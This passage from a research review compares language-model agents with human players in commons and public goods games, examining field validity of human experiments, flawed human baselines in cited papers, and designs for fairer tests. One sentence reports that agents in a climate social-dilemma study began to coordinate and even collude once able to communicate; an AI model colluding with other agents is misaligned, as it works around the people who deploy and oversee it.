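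A decisive experiment would train four versions of one base model. The first would be trained only to follow instructions, and the others would add training on human preferences, training in reasoning, or both. All four would play a one-round public goods game and a lake-fishing game with no announced end, with and without a goal stated in the prompt. If preference training makes models generous, it should raise giving in the public goods game when the prompt states no goal. If reasoning training mainly improves calculation, it should lower giving in that game but help preserve the lake. If reasoning training makes models greedy in general, they should overfish the lake too.

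## Whether the comparison with people is fair and holds outside the game

Most of the human results so far come from people playing for small sums in a laboratory. If their play has little to do with how people treat real forests and fisheries, agents could match it and still behave unlike people who share a real resource. Few researchers have compared commons experiments with behaviour outside them. In *Exploring External Validity of Common Pool Resource Experiments*, Gelcich, Guzman and colleagues (2013) knew of only four earlier studies that had, of which two found a match and two did not.

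### People who cooperate in both places

*Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld, 2010) used an experiment to measure the proportion of conditional cooperators in each of 49 Ethiopian groups that share forests, and compared it with the state of the group's forest. Groups with more conditional cooperators managed their forests more successfully, partly because these members did the work of monitoring. But cooperative people may not be enough. *The interdependence of rules and cooperative values in commons management* reports that forests did best where groups had both formal rules and cooperative values.

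Fehr and Leibbrandt (2011), in *A field study on cooperativeness and impatience*, studied fishermen who lived mainly from fishing grounds open to everyone. Those who cooperated more in the laboratory exploited the grounds less, and so did those who were more patient. Fehr and Leibbrandt treat cooperativeness and patience as separate traits. A one-round public goods game measures only cooperativeness, so a model that gives generously in that game could still overfish a lake.

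Gelcich and colleagues worked with 85 fishers on the coast of Chile, where unions can obtain exclusive rights to a stretch of seabed. Thirty came from three unions that managed their areas well and 25 from three that managed them badly. The other 30 belonged to no union and often poached. All the fishers played in groups of five from the same community, without talking, for about a day's income.

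Each player had a quota of 100 shellfish a round and could take up to 50 more. Every extra shellfish a player took left each of the other four with half a shellfish less. A selfish player therefore takes all 50. If all five players do so, the group excess is 250, while the social optimum is zero. From round 11, the computer inspected two of the five players each round and confiscated the whole harvest of anyone over the quota.

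| Players | Group's excess, round 1 | Round 10 | Round 11 | Round 20 | Average earnings (pesos) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-managed unions | 32 | 97 | 53 | 34 | 18,209 |
| Badly managed unions | 129 | 238 | 69 | 139 | 12,103 |
| No union | 184 | 224 | 165 | 215 | 9,021 |

The unions rank in the same order in the game as they do outside it. Members of the well-managed unions kept to the quota fairly well even under weak enforcement, and Gelcich and colleagues suggest that they had internalised it as a norm.

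Self-interest could also explain this. A player who takes 50 extra has a 60% chance of escaping inspection. If the other four take a total excess of *X*, keeping to the quota pays at least as well when

100 − X/2 ≥ 0.6 × (150 − X/2)

which simplifies to X ≤ 50. In the well-managed unions, the average excess after round 10 implies that any four players took between 22 and 45, so a selfish player who expected this would have obeyed too. In the badly managed unions, four players took about 55 in round 11, just enough to make cheating worthwhile, and the excess then grew. Players may therefore have differed mainly in what they expected of their neighbours. That would still link the game to life outside it, but the link would depend on whom people were playing with.

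### Fishermen who cooperated only on paper

In *From the Lab to the Field*, Stoop, Noussair and van Soest (2012) ran a social dilemma experiment at a commercial trout pond in the Netherlands. Recreational fishermen in anonymous groups of four could each catch up to two trout in each of six 40-minute periods. For each fish a member left uncaught, the other three received €2 each. Nearby ponds charged at most €3 per fish caught, so the €6 total was probably worth more to the group than the fish was to the person who caught it.

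Eight other groups fished under the same limits without the payments. Trout bite less in warm water, so comparing catches alone could mislead. Observers therefore also counted how often each person cast a line. Fishermen cast 0.59 times a minute without the payments and 0.63 times with them, and they caught at least as many fish with the payments as without. Stoop and colleagues found no sign of cooperation, even in the first period.

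They then ran a version with imaginary fish, in which players wrote down their catch and earned money for it. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation each group of players achieved, calculated from their average earnings.

| Players and setting | Groups | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Students in a laboratory | 8 | 16% |
| Fishermen in the pond's restaurant | 8 | 28% |
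| Fishermen at the pond, while fishing | 7 | 38% |

The fishermen cooperated more than the students, and more at the pond than indoors. They were willing to give up money to benefit strangers, but were unwilling to give up fishing for the same purpose.

One objection is that these people had come to fish, and full cooperation meant standing beside a pond for four hours without fishing. Stoop and colleagues answered it with a version in which restraint allowed more fishing. A group could catch up to eight trout in the first hour, and its limit for the next hour depended on how many of those it left uncaught. The best plan yielded 20 fish over four hours, while a group that caught all eight in the first hour had to leave. Players also received €5 per fish.

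Six of these eight groups still had fish left to catch in the last hour because trout are hard to catch, not because the fishermen held back. Average earnings imply a catch of about 12 fish per group. The fishermen cast just as often when few fish remained as when there were many, and no more often in the last hour, when they no longer had a reason to conserve. A reader who saw only the 75% survival rate would wrongly infer restraint, and could make the same mistake about agents that happen to name small numbers.

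The trout study is compatible with the Ethiopian and Chilean studies, which show that people who cooperate more than others in a game also tend to do so outside it. The trout study shows that the amount of cooperation in a game may not carry over to a different activity. Comparisons between agents and people mostly use amounts, such as tokens given or tons caught, which have less support as a guide to behavior outside the game.

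The fishermen in Stoop and colleagues' study could not talk to one another, and they fished as a hobby rather than for a living. The result may not apply to a village that depends on its catch and can meet to discuss it.

### Identical players and missing stakes

Even within a game, copies of one model can be as generous as people on average and still produce different group results. In the collective-risk game, six players must together give 120 units. As an invented example, suppose people give an average of 21 units each, with a standard deviation of 8. About 62% of their groups would reach the target, but six copies that each gave 21 would always reach it. If the average fell to 19, the copies would always fail, while 38% of the human groups would still succeed. Qwen3-235B's groups showed the same problem when nearly every copy withheld its last payment.

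Agents also have no money at stake, and a goal in the prompt does not fully replace it. People in a human experiment earn money for their points and decide for themselves how much they care about the other players. A prompt that tells a model to maximise its own points makes that decision for it, even though the experiment is meant to measure it. A prompt without a goal leaves the decision open but gives the model no reason to value points. Whether the prompt includes a goal can determine the result, as it did for Claude Haiku 4.5 when there was no risk of disaster.

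### Games that models may have read about

Textbooks and papers describe the standard games with their solutions. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that models retrieve these solutions from their training text instead of working them out. People have limited time and attention, so they depart from the theoretical answer in systematic ways. On Teo's account, a model that retrieves the answer skips the process that produces those departures, so it should play familiar games much as theory predicts.

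Some of the evidence that Teo collects does not fit the theory that models repeat textbook solutions from their training data. The textbook solution to a one-round prisoner's dilemma is to defect, yet GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. The theory fits reasoning models better, since most of those that Li and Shirado tested gave little or nothing in a one-round public goods game. But a model that worked out the solution would do the same. The training data may also describe how people usually play, so a human-like result could simply reproduce published data.

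Teo proposes testing whether a model makes the same choices when the game is paraphrased. That helps, but a new story can change behaviour for reasons unrelated to memory, as GovSim's switch from fish to sheep may have done. A more precise test would change the numbers so that the published answer becomes wrong.

### Tracing human figures to their sources

Teo lists 15 studies as comparisons of language models with people in strategic games. His table shows that nine took their human figures from earlier publications and two had none. Figures from earlier publications can be wrong, or can cover different rules or rounds from those the models played, as they did in the comparison with Gürerk's game.

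Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens used a commons game in which ten players share a pool of 100 tokens. Each can take between 0 and 10, and whatever remains triples and is shared equally:

income = own take + 3 × (100 − total take) / 10

Each token a player takes earns that player a net 0.7 tokens but lowers the group's total income by 2, so a selfish player takes 10 and the social optimum is to take none. According to the paper, people extract "40–60% of the socially optimal level". Because that level is zero in this game, the figure would mean that people take nothing.

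The paper cites two sources for the figure, Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* and a 2003 field experiment by Juan Camilo Cardenas. Janssen recounts that the book's evidence comes from field cases, not from laboratory measurements of extraction. Whatever Cardenas's experiment found, a percentage of its optimum cannot apply to a game whose optimum is zero. The figure may have started as the share of the possible gain that people achieve, which is a different quantity.

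Two of the paper's other figures for human players have similar problems. It cites Fehr and Gächter for the claim that fines reduce extraction by 30–60%, but their players contributed to a shared pot rather than extracting from one. It also reports that 50–60% of human groups reach the target in a collective-risk game when the risk is high. In the cited 2008 experiment, half the groups reached the target at 90% risk, whereas the models faced a 50% risk. These errors do not affect the paper's results for models, which it scores against theoretical benchmarks.

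The Chilean game offers a closer human baseline because, as in the models' game, the optimum is zero and selfish players are predicted to take the maximum. Over the first five rounds, the same length as the models' game, fishers' excess harvests ranged from 13% of the maximum in the well-managed unions to 81% among fishers without a union. A model that took half the maximum would look greedy or restrained depending on which of these groups it was compared with.

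### People and models in the same game

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models the rules and networks of an earlier human experiment, which allows a direct comparison without human figures from a different game. In each round, each player made a single choice to cooperate or defect, which applied to all their neighbours. For each neighbour who cooperated, a player earned 7 points by cooperating or 10 by defecting. Players earned nothing from neighbours who defected.

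One network was a regular grid of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. In a control condition, the neighbours changed every round. Cooperation varied greatly between models, and Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues chose Llama 4 for the detailed comparison because its average cooperation rate on the grid was closest to the human one. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates, in percentage points.

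| Condition | People: average | People: spread | Llama 4: average | Llama 4: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 37% | 17 | 29% | 7 |
| Grid, changing neighbours | 29% | 21 | 24% | 5 |
| Uneven network | 41% | 16 | 31% | 15 |
| Uneven network, changing neighbours | 32% | 21 | 36% | 9 |

The model's cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as people's did. But people on the grid differed from one another far more than the agents did. If every player cooperated at random 29% of the time for 50 rounds, their cooperation rates would have a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so most of the difference between the agents could be chance. Varying the temperature or giving the agents different personas did not make them differ enough, and agents running on a second model, Qwen3-32B, also differed too little.

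The agents also responded to their neighbours' earlier actions differently than people did. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random, because some people in the original experiment may have done the same. This made some patterns more human-like but did not correct the agents' decision rules.

The match in averages is limited evidence because, with nine models to choose from, one was likely to come fairly close by luck. The other conditions are a better test because they weren't used to choose the model. When neighbours changed every round, people cooperated less on both networks. Llama 4 cooperated less on the grid but more on the uneven network, so a researcher relying on it would have wrongly predicted the effect of stable neighbours there.

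*Evaluating LLM Agents as Human Simulators in Climate Social Dilemmas*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, also had people and models play the same game. Players acted as companies and investors deciding how much to spend on climate measures. The agents showed human-like tendencies to cooperate, and they began to coordinate and even collude once they could communicate. But their choices depended on how the prompt framed the situation, and they often needed explicit numerical help to reason reliably. GovSim's agents had similar weaknesses.

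### Whether agents' play predicts their work

Agents need their own version of the Ethiopian and Chilean tests, and Kumar and colleagues ran the most ambitious one so far. They tested 41 open models with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters in six games, usually with two groups of five copies playing five rounds. The games were the commons game, a version of it with fines, the collective-risk game, a public goods game and two games about teamwork.

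In the "weakest-link" game, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and earns twice the lowest effort anyone chose, minus their own effort. In the "O-Ring" game, two teams share a pool of tokens, which players draw to improve the quality of their work. A team's output depends on the product of its members' qualities, so one member who draws nothing ruins the team's output. But heavy drawing depletes the shared pool.

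The choice of game affected play far more than the choice of model did. Play was close to the social optimum in 64% of weakest-link results, 2.4% of public goods results and 0.5% of commons results. A tenfold increase in model size moved play about 0.06 towards the optimum, on a scale where 0 is the optimum and 1 is the Nash equilibrium. Asking agents to consider what the others were thinking moved it by 0.035.

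The same models then wrote scientific reports. Four teams of two or three agents worked in sequence on an invented ecology, medicine, mapping or fault-detection dataset with known answers. The teams shared a budget of between $0.50 and $10, which could run out before they finished. Over 17,388 runs, another model scored each report from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness. The table shows how much the predicted score changes when a model's measure in a game is one standard deviation higher, after adjusting for the model's size and ability.

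| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort, weakest-link | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| More given, collective-risk | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| More drawn from the pool, O-Ring | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| More taken, commons | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| More taken, commons with fines | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| More given to own group, public goods | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

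Kumar and colleagues conclude that cooperative behaviour in games predicts better reports, but their figures give this little support. Only O-Ring has the same sign for all three outcomes (quality, completeness and accuracy). Models that gave more in the public goods game wrote less accurate and less complete reports. A model that took one standard deviation more in both commons games would be predicted to score 0.13 higher on quality and 0.35 higher on completeness, but slightly lower on accuracy.

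The O-Ring result is also hard to interpret as a penalty for greed. By the paper's formula, if all ten players draw 5 tokens, production fails and they lose what they drew, but if they all draw 6, it succeeds and each gains 14. Players therefore need to draw about 6 tokens each, and only drawing more than that is wasteful.

The large, opposite effects of the two commons games on quality suggest a statistical problem. If models that take a lot in one version also do so in the other, the regression cannot reliably separate the two effects. It estimates the effects of 11 measures that vary only between models, using just 41 models. The 3,473 combinations of model and working conditions add little information about those measures. The regression treats these combinations as independent, so its margins of error are probably too small. Kumar and colleagues describe the result as an association,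 not proof of cause.

The idea still has practical appeal because all six games together take about a minute and a half, while a single report takes ten minutes. A stronger test would estimate the relationship from some models and then use it to predict the quality of other models' reports. It would also measure how much of the shared budget each team used, which is closer to overfishing than report quality is.

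### A fair test

A fair test would start with a lake whose numbers differ from GovSim's. Suppose five players share 120 tons of fish, each may take up to 24 tons a month, and whatever remains grows by half, up to the limit of 120. An agent that works out the new limit would take 8 tons, since the group can safely take 40. If all five agents instead repeated GovSim's rule of taking half the stock, each would take 12 tons, and the stock would fall to 90 tons after one month.

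Some groups would play a second version in which the lake always returns to 120 tons, no matter how much they take. Taking less in that version helps nobody, as in the trout groups without payments. The measure of conservation would be how much less players take when the stock can run down than when it always recovers. Agents that take 8 tons in both versions are not conserving, no matter how long their lake lasts.

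A better comparison would give people and agents the same instructions, information about when the game ends, and opportunities to talk. The people would play for enough money to matter to them and would come from at least two very different populations, such as students and working fishers. The agents would play with and without a stated goal, both in groups of copies of one model and in groups of different models.

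About 40 groups per condition would usually be enough to distinguish a 50% survival rate from an 80% one. That means 200 people per condition, or 40 agent runs with names and wording varied because repeated runs of one prompt may be nearly identical. The result would still apply only to the models tested.

To establish a match, researchers would need to compare not only averages but also how much individuals differ and how they respond to partners, using rounds in which four scripted players take either 4 or 12 tons each. They would choose the models and define a match before seeing any results.

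The last stage would compare play in the game with behavior outside it. For fishers, that could be their record in their own fishery. For agents, several teams could share a computing budget for real work, and in some cases later teams would depend on what earlier ones left. If the models that conserve fish also leave more of the budget for later teams, but use it freely when no other team needs it, the game would have measured something that matters outside it.
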